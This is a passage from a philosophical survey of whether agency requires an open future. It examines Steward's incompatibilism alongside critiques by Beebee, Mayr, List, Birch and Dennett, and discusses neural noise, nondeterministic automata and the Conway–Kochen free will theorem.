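Steward also concludes, in a passage Eagle quotes, that determinism is false, because some animals move themselves and they could do so only if the future were open. Many people find it incredible that anyone could establish this by thinking about animals such as cats, because they regard determinism as a question for physicists.

She answers that determinism is a claim about all facts, including that a pair of binoculars is broken or that a stock market has crashed. Physicists may discover laws for particles, but the claim that particles fix everything else is disputed metaphysics. She therefore denies that only physics could answer the question. She accepts that physicists might one day prove determinism true, and says she would then have to withdraw her claim that agency is essentially indeterministic.

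The first part of this reply is fair, because a philosopher may reasonably ask whether the laws of physics cover everything that happens. But the concession at the end weakens the original argument. If Steward would respond to a proof of determinism by revising her account of agency rather than denying that agents exist, then she is more confident that there are agents than that they need an open future. Eagle expects most people to respond in the same way, and to go on calling animals agents even if physicists found deterministic laws for every particle in an animal's body.

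### Influence from the top down

Steward's account requires a whole animal to influence its own parts, and she defends this with an argument about coincidence. When she types a paragraph, she has to keep her balance, look at the screen, think of what to say and move eight fingers in the right order. Earlier physical events might explain each of these, but not why they all happen together.

Steward contrasts the events in a typist's body with Aristotle's story of a man who goes to a well for a drink and meets ruffians who kill him. His presence has a cause and so does theirs, but nothing explains why they coincided. The events in the typist's body can't be a coincidence of that sort, so Steward concludes that some higher-level system must coordinate them, and that the animal is the highest such system.

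Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, questions whether this requires any gap in the lower-level laws. A clock supports her doubt. Its hands keep in step because gears connect them, so the arrangement of the whole explains the coordination, even though the clock may be deterministic. Similarly, the intention of the man on the ladder could make a difference to whether he climbed even if his brain state was sufficient for his movements.

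Beebee finds another reason for doubt in Steward's own book. Steward insists that a car can demolish a wall even though the facts about its mass and speed were enough to bring the wall down, so the car and those facts are not rival causes. But then an animal and the facts about its neurons need not be rival causes either, and the animal could act even if those facts were enough to determine what it did.

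Steward also holds that the laws limit what animals can do without fixing even the probabilities of their actions. Beebee objects that Steward's argument doesn't support this. If a law gave the woman at the corner a 0.9 probability of turning left, her turning left still wouldn't be guaranteed, so she could settle the matter by turning.

Beebee concedes that the strength of these objections depends on where one starts. Someone who is sure that laws cover everything that happens will demand a very strong argument before accepting that agency is incompatible with this. Steward thinks nobody has good grounds for being sure. Anyone who agrees with her can accept that agents need an open future without having to doubt that agents exist, so a weaker argument may be enough to make the claim attractive.

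### Anscombe on intentional action

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had suggested something similar in her lecture "Causality and Determination" (1971). She held that human freedom requires physical indeterminism, and added that the intentional actions of other animals may require it too, even though we don't call those animals free. She did not argue for this second claim in the lecture. Mayr (2022), in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*, examines three arguments that might support it and rejects them all, at least for non-human animals.

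The first is Anscombe's own, from a later paper. She argued that if particles behave deterministically, they cause everything that happens, and saying that a cat crouched because it saw a bird is only a manner of speaking. Mayr replies that determinism is a claim about what the past fixes, not how it fixes it. He borrows an example from Paul Humphreys, in which several small-scale features fuse into a single new state and no longer exist separately. The earlier features may determine everything that follows, but they do so by producing the fused state, which then produces the rest. The example shows that determinism does not by itself prevent larger things from having effects, though it leaves open whether anything like this fusion happens when a cat sees a bird.

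The second argument is that an agent has nothing left to do if earlier events have made the result necessary. Mayr imagines bank robbers who terrify a clerk so much that he can't help opening the safe. Their threats make it necessary that the safe will soon be open, but only by making it necessary that the clerk opens it, and he may be the only person who can. The case would be different if the robbers already knew the code and had started to open the safe themselves, since it would then open whatever the clerk did.

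One objection is that the clerk is only a link in the chain, like people who catch a virus. They have a necessary part in their infection but do not do anything. Mayr thinks they are passive because of where the result comes from, not because it was inevitable. A thing is active to the extent that its own nature, rather than its surroundings, explains what happens. This is so if the same surroundings could have led to a different result in a different thing, and if somewhat different surroundings might still have led to the same result in this one. Luther's refusal to recant passes this test even if his character made it inevitable.

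Mayr applies this to Steward's claim that an agent must be the source of what it does. Steward may be thinking of a source as something that starts a new chain of events. But she says that unconscious fidgeting belongs to a person because the person can stop it, reverse it or change its speed. On that description, the agent is more like a supervisor who steps in when necessary. Stepping in has to change how things would otherwise have gone, and it can do that even if it was determined.

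The third argument concerns what is special about intentional action. A cat stalking a bird must be ready to change course if the bird moves, but Mayr sees no conflict between this and determinism, just as there was none for the gun that follows its target. He also argues that deliberation has a point even if only one decision is possible, as long as that decision is fixed through the person's thinking and not regardless of it. Responding to reasons does not require an open future either, at least when the goal is given. A deterministic computer can work out how to cut a building's energy costs, taking into account that insulation reduces them.

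People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing and can adopt new ones because they judge them to be good. This ability seems to let them go beyond any fixed program, and Mayr leaves open whether it is compatible with determinism. He does not think that animals without language have this ability, so it could not support Anscombe's suggestion about them.

### When physics leaves the outcome open

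Some biologists think the world is open in the way Steward requires. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell argued in *Free Agents* (2023) that the physical events inside an organism do not fix what it will do next, and that this leaves room for the organism's own organisation to determine what it does. Potter's thesis *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), which Mitchell supervised, develops the physical side of this view.

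Potter objects to the way philosophers usually imagine indeterminism, as a chain of events that is deterministic except for an occasional random link where a quantum event has disturbed the brain. An agent could hardly control such interruptions. Potter thinks physics supports a different picture, "pervasive indefiniteness", in which physical systems never have perfectly exact states. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more definite a particle's position is, the less definite its momentum. He takes this to be a fact about particles, not a limit on measurement. The world would then never have a complete and exact state that could determine the future, so the future would always be underdetermined.

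He therefore thinks philosophers should ask where control comes from instead of where freedom comes from. If many futures are always physically possible, we need to explain how an agent brings about the one it wants and prevents the others. He answers that a living thing's organisation constrains its parts, and that behaviour depends mainly on what patterns of brain activity mean to the animal and much less on their exact physical details.

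The physics is less settled than this argument requires. Potter rejects theories in which hidden variables determine the result of each measurement, and cites Bell's theorem against them. But the theorem excludes only local theories of this kind, in which distant events can't affect one another instantly, and the deterministic Bohmian theories are not local. Potter also says in a note that the interpretation of quantum indeterminacy is "far from settled".

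He also argues that the early universe was too small to hold the information needed to predict everything that has happened since, including the invention of the iPhone. That inference is too quick, because a deterministic world does not have to contain a record of its future. For example, the rule for the Champernowne sequence fits in one sentence but determines every digit of an endless, disorderly series.

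Even if Potter is right about physics, an organism's organisation and situation may together fix what it does. The organism is then deterministic at the level of its organisation, even though its particles are not. It acts by closing off possibilities, and a compatibilist could accept the whole account. If its organisation and situation instead leave several actions possible, something must explain how the organism rather than chance decides between them. Potter takes this second view and proposes a model of decision-making in which more than one action is physically open and the agent has enough control to choose one. Like every theory of undetermined choice, the model has to answer the luck objection.

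### What neural noise shows

Nerve cells behave irregularly. The channels in their membranes, which let charged particles through, open and close at unpredictable moments. An impulse that reaches a synapse, the junction with another cell, often fails to release any of the chemical that would pass the signal on.

In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same electric current into nerve cells from a rat's cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of a cell's impulses drifted apart between trials. When the current fluctuated, as a cell's natural input does, the impulses came at nearly the same times in each trial, often to within a millisecond.

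Such experiments show that a cell's response can vary when its input does not, and that the amount of variation depends on the input. At the level of inputs and impulses, then, nerve cells can be non-deterministic. But the experimenters repeated only the current and could not put every molecule in the cell back where it had been. The jostling of molecules might explain the differences even if each collision were deterministic. The experiment on fruit flies in an empty arena likewise did not show that more than one future was open to them, because keeping a fly's stimulus the same does not keep its complete state the same.

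If quantum chance affects the molecules and the brain sometimes amplifies the effects, an animal in exactly the same state might do different things. That would satisfy Steward's requirement that the future be open, but it would not show that the animal settled which thing it did, since noise by itself is independent of what the animal wants. To show that, researchers would need evidence that the animal controls how the noise affects it, as the rats seemed to do when they switched to random choice against a strong opponent. But this sort of control doesn't depend on whether the noise comes from quantum chance.

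### Breaking a tie

The philosopher Hugh Desmond gives "openness" a different meaning. In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, he argues that natural selection, not physics, has to leave the outcome open. He uses the analogy of a judge who calculates sentences from a table, taking off a fixed percentage for each mitigating factor. This judge isn't deliberating, because the people who wrote the table already did that. A judge deliberates only if the rules leave the sentence undecided and he or she has to weigh the details of the case.

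An animal is in a similar position when its inherited goals conflict. A lion approaches a grazing gazelle. Evolution has given the gazelle tendencies to feed and to flee, but it can't do both, and it may have inherited no rule for a lion at exactly this distance when it is exactly this hungry. Desmond calls this a symmetry between the goals, and says that the gazelle itself breaks it by running or staying. He takes the idea from physics. The atoms in a hot piece of iron have no preferred magnetic direction, but as the iron cools, the atoms in each region line up in one direction.

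Desmond holds that some detail of what the gazelle sees or feels always determines whether it runs or stays, since he counts a choice without decisive input as mere noise. He therefore describes his account as compatible with determinism and even incompatible with causal indeterminism. The account requires only that the animal's inherited goals and the type of situation leave both actions open. This is non-determinism at a fairly coarse level of description, and it can exist even if the gazelle's complete state allows only one next move.

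Desmond's treatment of inanimate objects is less convincing. A rock balanced on a ledge might fall to the left or the right until a gust of wind breaks the symmetry. He denies that the rock is an agent because Newton's laws fix in advance how it will respond to the wind. But if determinism is true, physical laws also fix in advance how the gazelle will respond to the lion, so Desmond can't use this reason to deny agency to the rock but not to the gazelle. It would be better to say that the gazelle, unlike the rock, weighs its hunger against the danger, and would have weighed them differently if the lion had been further away.

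### Open given what?

Steward and her critics agree that an agent can't settle something that will happen whatever the agent does. If the robbers are already opening the safe, the clerk does not settle whether it opens. They disagree about whether an agent can settle something that the past has fixed only through the agent.

Suppose a cat is stalking a mouse on the far side of a bush. It looks left, sees dry leaves, and goes right. In a deterministic world, the state of things the day before implied that the cat would go right, but only because it implied that the cat would look and see the leaves. If the leaves had been on the right, the cat would have gone left. For Steward, the cat settles its route only if going left was still possible given the whole past and the laws of nature. For Clarke, Eagle and Mayr, the past may fix the route as long as it does so through what the cat itself does.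 The route is then undecided in the ordinary sense until the cat has looked and moved.

Neither standard is enough to pick out agents. On Steward's standard, as she accepts, an atom that decays by chance settles when it decays. On the weaker standard, a thermostat settles whether the heating comes on. Both sides must therefore add a requirement about how an animal perceives its situation and controls its movements. Compatibilists think that once this is added, agency does not also require an open future. Steward replies that without an open future, the cat would just be a place where earlier events produce later ones, however cleverly it avoided the leaves.

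## Can several options be open to an agent in a deterministic world?

Steward thinks agents need more than one future to be possible given the whole past and the laws of nature. Several philosophers and scientists agree that agents need alternatives, but they think alternatives can exist in a deterministic world.

### Trying and failing

Pursuing a goal seems to require alternatives because trying implies that one might fail, as the lion often fails to catch its gazelle. Babcock and McShea make the same argument about acorns, most of which squirrels eat. They ask what point there would be in saying that acorns aim to become oaks if every acorn became one no matter what.

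Saying that a lion might fail to catch a gazelle can mean two things. The weaker claim is that chasing a gazelle doesn't guarantee catching it. If lions catch one gazelle in four, this is true even if the wind, the ground and the gazelle's first turn determine how each chase ends. The stronger claim is that a particular lion, on a particular hunt, could have either caught the gazelle or missed it with every detail the same.

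Trying doesn't require that success and failure both be possible. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible with a ruler and compasses. The dung beetles that kept rolling their balls at a locked door couldn't have got through either. People can also try to do something they are bound to achieve, as when someone braces herself to lift a box that turns out to be empty. In each case there is an effort directed at a result.

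### Free with respect to what?

Babcock and McShea accept that goal-directed things need some freedom, but argue that freedom is always freedom from something in particular, such as debt or tyranny. Nothing could be free from every constraint, because a thing with no constraints would have no nature of its own and no contact with its surroundings.

They illustrate this with a helium balloon drifting about a room. Suppose that physical laws determine every movement of the balloon and every collision between the atoms inside it. The atoms have to go wherever the balloon goes, but the balloon's movement doesn't fix where each atom is within it. The atoms are therefore free with respect to the balloon, even though everything in the room is determined.

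Babcock and McShea call a larger structure that guides the things inside it a "field". A thing can depart from the direction a field gives it in three ways. Something of its own size can knock it off course, as when a swimming bacterium hits a grain of sand. Another field can act on it, as when the wind blows a beach ball against the current of a river. Or the cause can be inside it, as when an employee ignores a demand to work harder. Babcock and McShea call this third kind of departure "autonomous freedom", and it is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by freedom.

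A self-driving car has some autonomous freedom. Satellite navigation guides it along a route, but it uses its own sensors and steering to avoid potholes and pedestrians. The swerves would look like noise to someone who had only the navigation data, but they make sense given what the sensors detect, and the car's algorithms determine every one of them.

Babcock and McShea contrast this with a car that has no sensors, in which engineers have programmed every turn of the wheel for each possible journey. That car has no freedom in their sense, and it is not goal-directed either, because it would never get back on course if a pothole jolted it sideways. This supports their claim that goal-directedness and freedom go together, since a car can correct its course only if its destination doesn't fix its every movement.

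However, neither car has more than one possible future. Babcock and McShea describe freedom as the capacity for some outcomes to have been otherwise, but the balloon doesn't give any particular atom this capacity. Many positions for the atom are compatible with the balloon's position, but the complete state of the gas fixes exactly one. They expect opponents to say that they have "rejigged the concept to fit our purposes". This seems a fair complaint about one of their examples, in which a bus passenger gains freedom from the bus's direction when another passenger bumps into him. To answer it, they would need to show that an outcome left open by a partial description can be a real alternative.

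### List's two levels

Christian List argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014) that people can have alternatives in a deterministic world. He later defended this view at length in his book *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019). Both works are about free will, but in *Agential possibilities* (2023) List is inclined to agree with Steward that agency itself requires open possibilities. Babcock and McShea compare their view to List's.

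Many compatibilists say that a person could have acted otherwise if she would have succeeded had she tried. List thinks this is too weak. Someone might have an obsession so strong that she could never try to do anything else, even though she would succeed if she tried. A general ability is not enough either. A pianist who can usually play a Beethoven sonata may freeze and be unable to play it at an audition. List therefore requires that acting otherwise be possible, not just that it would happen in other circumstances.

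He sets out the case against compatibilism roughly as follows:

1. Free will requires that more than one action is possible for the agent.
2. If determinism is true, only one future is physically possible.
3. If only one future is physically possible, only one action is possible for the agent.
4. Therefore, free will is incompatible with determinism.

List accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, which he calls the linking assumption. Physical possibility depends on the complete physical state of the world, but he argues that what is possible for an agent depends on the agent's state and surroundings as described by our best theory of human behaviour. That theory includes beliefs, desires and streets, but not the position of every particle.

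A person's state as an agent can't differ unless something physical differs. But several physical states can realise the same state of the agent, just as several could realise the same intention in the man on the ladder.

Suppose the woman on her way to the station is in state A. She wants to catch her train, and she knows that she can go through the park or along the street. Two physical states, s1 and s2, both realise A, and differ only in a few molecules in her brain. The laws of nature are deterministic and have these results:

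| Physical state now | Her state now | Next physical state | Her next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | A | s3 | B: she goes through the park |
| s2 | A | s4 | C: she goes along the street |

Each physical state has exactly one successor, but the agent-level state A is sometimes followed by B and sometimes by C. The same system is therefore deterministic at the physical level and non-deterministic at the agent's level. The billiard table described in quarters was a similar case.

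List proves the general point using whole histories. Let h and h′ be two possible physical histories of the world. Determinism means that if h and h′ are the same up to time t, they are the same forever. Let σ be the rule that turns each physical history into a history of agents and their surroundings. If h and h′ have always differed in some tiny physical detail, σ(h) and σ(h′) may still be the same up to t and differ afterwards. List counts an action as possible for an agent at t if it happens in some history that matches the actual one up to t at the agent's level.

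This shows only that agents could have alternatives in a deterministic world. If s2 also led to a state in which the woman went through the park, B would be the only possible successor of A. List therefore needs a reason to think that people's states do leave several actions open.

### Why List thinks the alternatives are real

List's reason, which he takes from scientific practice, is that our best guide to what exists in any domain is the best theory of that domain. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* gives the example of someone who denies that unemployment exists because it is not a concept in quantum mechanics. This would be absurd, because economists and sociologists need the concept to explain what they study.

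List thinks we need the concept of choice in the same way. If one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day, it would be extremely hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but they are easy to explain if each driver understood his passenger's destination and decided to take him there. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists disagree about much else, but they all describe people as choosing between options. Some theories even predict that adding an option nobody takes can change which of the others people choose. List concludes that we should provisionally accept the alternatives as real.

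He admits that this could turn out to be wrong. If psychologists found laws by which a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances determined her every action, she would have no alternatives in his sense. He thinks this is unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing usually explain only part of the differences in people's behaviour.

One objection is that these theories may need only options that people *believe* they have. List replies that economists distinguish the options available to someone from the smaller set that she considers. A person choosing a phone may have forty models available and consider only three. List also thinks it would be strange to treat possibility as real in chemistry and biology but imaginary in economics.

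This is a good answer to the suggestion that options exist only in the imagination, but an option can be available without being possible in List's formal sense. An economist who says that all forty phones are available means that they are in the shop, that the customer can afford any of them, and that he would get whichever one he asked for. She is not claiming that, for each phone, some arrangement of molecules would realise exactly his present beliefs and tastes and lead him to buy it.

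The difference matters in the case of Martin Luther. List holds that Luther could have recanted, though refusing was the only choice he could fully endorse. He uses this to answer the charge that an undetermined choice would be a fluke, since an action can be one of several possible ones and still be the only one that makes sense to the agent. But on List's definition, recanting was possible only if some physical state could have realised exactly Luther's convictions and situation and still led him to recant. A theorist would include recanting among Luther's options, but that doesn't show that there was such a state. It may show only that he would have recanted if he had chosen to, which is the reading List rejected as too weak. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, similarly doubts that List escapes a merely hypothetical conception of possibility.

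### Is the openness only ignorance?

The most common objection to List is that the woman is in fact in either s1 or s2, and if she is in s1, she will go through the park. On this view, the street seems to be an option only because people don't know her exact physical state.

List gives three replies to the objection. First, if scientists need the facts at some level to explain something, they should take those facts seriously. Second, the claim that A leaves two actions open is about what follows from A, whereas the objection also brings in the physical state. Third, there may be no most fundamental level. List and Marcus Pivato showed that one can consistently describe a world with an endless series of ever finer levels that alternate between deterministic and non-deterministic. Such a world would be deterministic or non-deterministic only at a given level, not overall.

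The endless series of levels supports List's argument less than it seems to. Every non-deterministic level in that world has a deterministic one below it, and the state at that lower level fixes everything that happens above it. An incompatibilist could therefore still say that the woman's route was fixed.

List's point about what follows from A is stronger. Someone who knew the position of every particle would still agree that A can lead to either B or C, just as someone who knows every voter's name can agree that being a voter doesn't determine which party a person supports. So the openness is a fact about A, not a gap in anyone's knowledge. But the objector may be asking about a different fact. The woman is in state A by being in s1, and the objector wants to know whether *she* could have gone along the street, not whether someone in state A could have.

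The difference also appears in the probabilities. If s1 and s2 are equally likely, the probability of B given A is one half, but the probability of B given A and s1 is 1. Both statements are true, but List and his critics disagree about which is relevant to what she can do. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds his own probabilistic model, using assumptions he says List is committed to, and argues that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent's level.

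### Does the physical past count?

In *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, Birch (2020) traces the disagreement to List's definition of what is possible for an agent. List requires a possible history to match the actual past only at the agent's level, so its physical past may differ. An incompatibilist thinks the physical past also limits what people can do. Birch therefore thinks List's definition assumes compatibilism and can't be used to argue for it.

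Birch leaves it open which histories an agent can bring about, but adds the condition that they must be physically possible. He can then rebuild an argument made famous by Peter van Inwagen, which runs roughly as follows for the woman in s1:

1. The first state of the universe, the laws of physics and the way physical states realise agents' states together entail that she goes through the park.
2. In every future open to her, the first state of the universe, the laws and this relation between the levels are as they actually are.
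3. Whatever follows from facts that hold in every future open to her also holds in every future open to her.
4. Therefore, she goes through the park in every future open to her.

List called this kind of argument a category mistake because it mixes talk about physics with talk about what agents can do. Birch replies that people often mix the two without talking nonsense. For example, someone can correctly say that she can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating. List himself mixes levels when he says that agents' states depend on physical ones.

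Birch's reply shows that the argument makes sense, but it does not prove List wrong, because a compatibilist can reject the condition that whatever is open to an agent must be physically possible given the whole physical past. Birch acknowledges this but thinks many compatibilists would rather keep the condition.

*Compatibilist Libertarianism* argues that physical information can be relevant to what an agent is able to do. Suppose a prisoner's cell has a lock that will open in a minute only if a certain atom is in the right place. The atom is in the wrong place, but nothing in the prisoner's mind or visible surroundings reflects this. In another history with the same past at the agent's level, the atom is in the right place and the prisoner walks out. It is therefore possible for him to walk out on List's definition, but most people would say that the lock makes it impossible. List mentions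 that the definition could be strengthened by requiring that the agent would also succeed if she tried. The prisoner would then not count as able to leave, since pushing at the door would achieve nothing, but the woman would still count as able to reach the street, since she would get there if she turned towards it.

List also appeals to the ordinary meaning of "can". According to the linguist Angelika Kratzer, people always use the word relative to some set of facts, which they often leave unstated. A traveller can fly from London to Paris given the available transport, but perhaps not given her bank balance. List argues that when we ask whether Brutus could have spared Caesar, we mean given his capacities as an agent, not given the world's entire physical history.

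This is probably right about most conversations. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, also defends compatibilism by arguing that what counts as possible depends on the context, though he calls List's use of the agent's level "questionable". But an incompatibilist can accept Kratzer's account and still say that whether anyone really acts depends on what is possible given the entire physical history. Steward requires this kind of openness, and List's alternatives don't provide it. List does establish that even if physics is deterministic, people's beliefs, desires and surroundings need not determine their behaviour. Coins and the weather are open in the same sense, so this openness can't by itself make something an agent.

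### Applying the test to machines

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) asks the same question about AI systems. He argues that a system has free will, in what he calls a pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense, if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. He says we should apply this test rather than look for a mysterious property, require the system's algorithms to be indeterministic or ask whether it is unpredictable. Always giving the same output for the same input and seed would not count against a program on this test.

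### The program that did not castle

Dennett had already used chess programs to explain what a deterministic machine could have done. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), which draws on work with Christopher Taylor, he imagines programs that play each other repeatedly on a deterministic computer. A pseudo-random number generator makes the games differ, but the same seed always produces the same series of games.

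Suppose that a program in one of these games does not castle (move its king to a safer square), although castling would have been better. If every digit in the computer stays the same, it could not have castled. Dennett thinks this is rarely what people want to know. It is more informative to look at slightly different games, such as ones in which the generator was at another point in its cycle. If the program castles in a good number of them, it could have castled in the original game and only just missed the move. If it never castles in such positions because it never searches far enough ahead to find the benefit, it could not have castled in the original game either.

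The distinction is useful to a programmer, because the program that only just missed the move may need little fixing, whereas the other needs a better search method. It is also an objective distinction between two deterministic machines, since anyone who ran the games would get the same results.

But the answer depends on which games count as similar. Neither program could have castled if similar games may differ only in details that never affect play, but both could have if the programs themselves may differ. List reports that Taylor and Dennett allow some "wiggle room" around the actual situation, and thinks this may seem somewhat ad hoc. His own rule is less flexible because it admits exactly those histories that match at the agent's level.

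Critics also say that Dennett changes the question. They asked whether the program could have castled in that game, from that state, and he tells them what it does from other states. J. L. Austin gave a famous example of the kind of claim they mean. A golfer who misses a short putt may insist that he could have holed it in exactly the conditions he faced. Dennett answered that the golfer would support this by taking more putts, which would never be under exactly the same conditions. If ten out of ten go in, we accept that he could have holed the one he missed.

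Dennett is right about how people test such claims, but the ten putts may be evidence only of the golfer's general skill. Even if the pianist who froze at the audition played the sonata perfectly ten times at home, it would still be doubtful that she could have played it at the audition. An incompatibilist will say that if determinism is true, everyone is always in the pianist's position. A compatibilist can answer that the pianist's fear would have stopped her in any similar audition, while nothing of the kind stopped the golfer, and that this is why we describe them differently. As with the throw of the dice, we would learn nothing about how good the program is from an exact replay, so the varied games are more useful for understanding agents.

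### Putting the decision inside the agent

Two recent models deal less with alternatives than with how a physical system could decide. In *Agency*, Killeen (2025) describes action as produced by nested control systems, each of which uses negative feedback as the boat's steering gear does. The hierarchy runs from simple muscle reflexes up to actions that an animal learns because of their results, and higher systems set the goals of lower ones.

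The highest system is the Self, which Killeen describes as the brain's model of the agent. It usually leaves familiar actions to run automatically. Someone who drives the same route to work every day hardly thinks about it, but she has to reconsider if the road is closed. On Killeen's account, she does this by simulating possible plans with the neural systems she would use to carry them out. The Self is "a colloquy of command modules wearing the avatar of the agent", not an extra thing in the brain.

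This explains how one system can act automatically at some times and deliberately at others. It also avoids Hobart's complaint about the horse inside the locomotive, as long as the Self is all the modules together and not a separate thing that directs them. It is less clear that Killeen reconciles agency with determinism. He places control systems on a range from "clearly deterministic" to "clearly volitional", but these aren't opposite ends of one scale, because a system that simulates five plans and picks the best is more flexible than a reflex but may be just as deterministic. If higher modules set the goals of lower ones, something must also set the goals at the top. If deterministic feedback among the modules sets those goals, the model is a detailed form of compatibilism, and Steward's objection applies to it as much as to any other form.

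In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) want to give the agent laws of its own. They distinguish four levels of agency, in which a system pursues a goal, switches between goals, generates goals, or itself determines what it does. They call the fourth level "agent determinism" and think debates about free will usually concern it.

Some researchers begin with the difficulty of finding where an action starts. Muscles move because motor neurons fire. Those neurons fire because of activity in the cortex, which has earlier causes. No neuron in this network obviously began the action. They conclude that causes at a single level can't explain how an agent starts anything, so they look for a higher-level cause that acts on the lower level.

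An ordinary higher-level quantity can't cause changes in the lower-level quantities that determine it. The average of a set of numbers, for example, can't change unless at least one of the numbers does, so a change in the average can't come first and cause the change in the numbers. Ohmura and colleagues therefore use several higher-level quantities and an index that selects how to combine them. They argue that each resulting expression depends on the lower level but the sequence of index values does not, so that sequence can follow its own laws. Feedback then changes the lower level until it fits the expression the index has selected.

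A person drinking from a glass is a simple example. When the index is 1, feedback reduces the distance from her hand to the glass, and when it is 2, feedback reduces the distance from the glass to her mouth. Under a higher-level law, the index changes from 1 to 2 once she has grasped the glass. This change helps to cause the later movement towards her mouth, and it can happen without any change in the position of her hand.

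The claim that the index sequence doesn't depend on the lower level is doubtful. The index need not depend on the position of her hand, but something in her brain must differ when the index is 2 instead of 1, or the index could not affect her muscles. In a computer, the index would be a number in memory, which is also a physical state. Once we include the physical state that stores the index, the index does depend on the lower level. If physics is deterministic, the complete physical state fixes the whole sequence.

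Ohmura and colleagues could insist that the index is independent of even the complete physical state. They do say that the lower level's dynamics alone can't explain how their system behaves. But if the index were independent in this way, two people in exactly the same physical state could go on to move differently because their indices differed, so physics would be incomplete. The laws at the two levels together might still allow only one future, but it would be hard to maintain, as Ohmura and colleagues do, that the system never violates physical laws.

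## Is non-determinism too broad a concept to characterise agency?

Steward uses "indeterminism" for openness in the physical world, and List uses it for openness at the level of people's beliefs and surroundings. A world could have either without the other. Other people use the word for an observer's ignorance, or for something that a set of rules leaves unspecified. So the claim that agents are non-deterministic systems could have any of these four meanings. Each kind of indeterminism also occurs in things that nobody takes for agents.

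### Four kinds of non-determinism

Radioactive decay is the usual example of physical chance. A carbon-14 atom has a 50% probability of decaying within about 5,700 years, and if decay really involves chance, nothing about the atom beforehand determines when it will happen. The atom has more than one possible future, but it does nothing to bring any of them about.

Suppose a forecaster records the temperature, pressure and wind at a hundred stations every morning. Two mornings with identical records may be followed by rain on one day and sunshine on the other, because the air differed in ways that the instruments did not measure. Like the woman's route in List's example, the weather is then non-deterministic at the level of the forecaster's records, even if physics is deterministic.

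A shuffled deck of cards illustrates an observer's ignorance. Someone who sees only the backs of the cards has about 5.7 bits of uncertainty about the top card and about 226 bits about the order of the whole deck. Peeking at the top card removes their uncertainty about it without changing the deck. The deck is not, strictly speaking, non-deterministic, because its order was fixed when the shuffling stopped.

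Computer scientists use "nondeterministic" in another sense, from a 1959 paper by Michael Rabin and Dana Scott. They studied automata, abstract machines that read a string of symbols one at a time and move between a finite number of states. In a deterministic automaton, the present state and the next symbol fix the next state. In a nondeterministic one, the rules may allow several next states, without giving their probabilities. The machine accepts a string if at least one permitted series of moves ends in an accepting state.

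For example, a machine with states A, B and C can recognise strings of 0s and 1s whose second-to-last symbol is 1. It starts in A and may stay there whatever it reads, but it may also move to B when it reads a 1. From B, any symbol takes it to C, the accepting state, which has no exits. It accepts 0110 because it can stay in A for the first two symbols, move to B on the second 1 and reach C on the final 0.

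Rabin and Scott proved that for every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings. So recognising the strings in this example does not require guessing which 1 is the second-to-last symbol. The deterministic machine keeps track of all the states the original could be in. Here it needs only four states, which stand for A alone, A or B, A or C, and any of the three. Neither machine makes a choice, because the nondeterministic machine's rules only leave open which state comes next.

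### The free will of particles

Some people think physical chance deserves to be called freedom. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen argued in *The Free Will Theorem* (2006) that if experimenters have free will, then elementary particles must have a share of it too. In *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008), they derived the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

The theorem is about a kind of particle that gives the answer 0 or 1 when someone measures a certain property, its squared spin, in a chosen direction. It rests on three assumptions:

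- **SPIN.** Measurements in three directions at right angles always give two 1s and one 0.
- **TWIN.** Physicists can prepare pairs of particles that give the same answer whenever they are measured in the same direction, however far apart they are.
- **MIN.** Two experimenters who are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time can each choose directions freely, and neither particle's answer depends on the choice made at the other end.

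Suppose the past and the directions chosen did determine each particle's results. By MIN, the second particle's result in a given direction can't depend on which three directions the first experimenter picks. By TWIN, the first particle's result in that direction must be the same as the second's. The first particle's result would therefore be the same whichever other two directions the experimenter measured along with it, so a single list could give its result for every direction. By SPIN, any three directions at right angles to each other would have exactly one 0 between them on this list. But Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved that no such list is possible, and 33 directions are enough to show this. The past therefore does not determine the particles' results.

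"Free" here means only that the response is not a function of the past. *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) similarly defines a free response as one that is not determined by earlier events from which light could have reached the particle. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) objects that this definition is purely negative. It argues that we value experimenters' freedom because they can make choices, not because the past leaves those choices undetermined, and that we have no reason to think particles make choices. On this view, experimenters have an active kind of freedom and particles have at most a passive kind.

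Conway and Kochen's own arguments support this objection. They allow a computer program with a pseudo-random number generator to replace the experimenters, as long as the particles have no access to the program, though they add that someone would still need free will to choose the generator. They also describe a toy universe in which a reader can decide the results of experiments by "freely choosing (or throwing a coin)". Their argument works the same either way, and a definition that treats choosing and tossing a coin alike can't help us identify agents.

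They deny that their particles are merely random, because the measurement results of two twinned particles match in a way that no list of random numbers drawn up in advance could reproduce. Even if this is right, the match is between the two particles' results, not between a particle's result and anything it needs or is trying to achieve.

The theorem does not refute determinism either, since it assumes that the experimenters' choices are not determined. According to *On some (so-called) paradoxes of quantum physics* (2019), some critics say that the theorem's premises already contain the indeterminism it is meant to prove. Conway and Kochen themselves accept that determinism is logically consistent, though they think there is no longer any evidence for it.

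### Torpedoes, clocks, bacteria and roulette wheels

The examples so far show non-determinism without agency. To see how non-determinism relates to goals, we also need deterministic examples. Three of the cases in this table come from Rosenblueth and colleagues, and the fourth comes from biology.

| | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A target-seeking torpedo | A clock |
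| Noisy or random | A bacterium climbing a food gradient | A roulette wheel |

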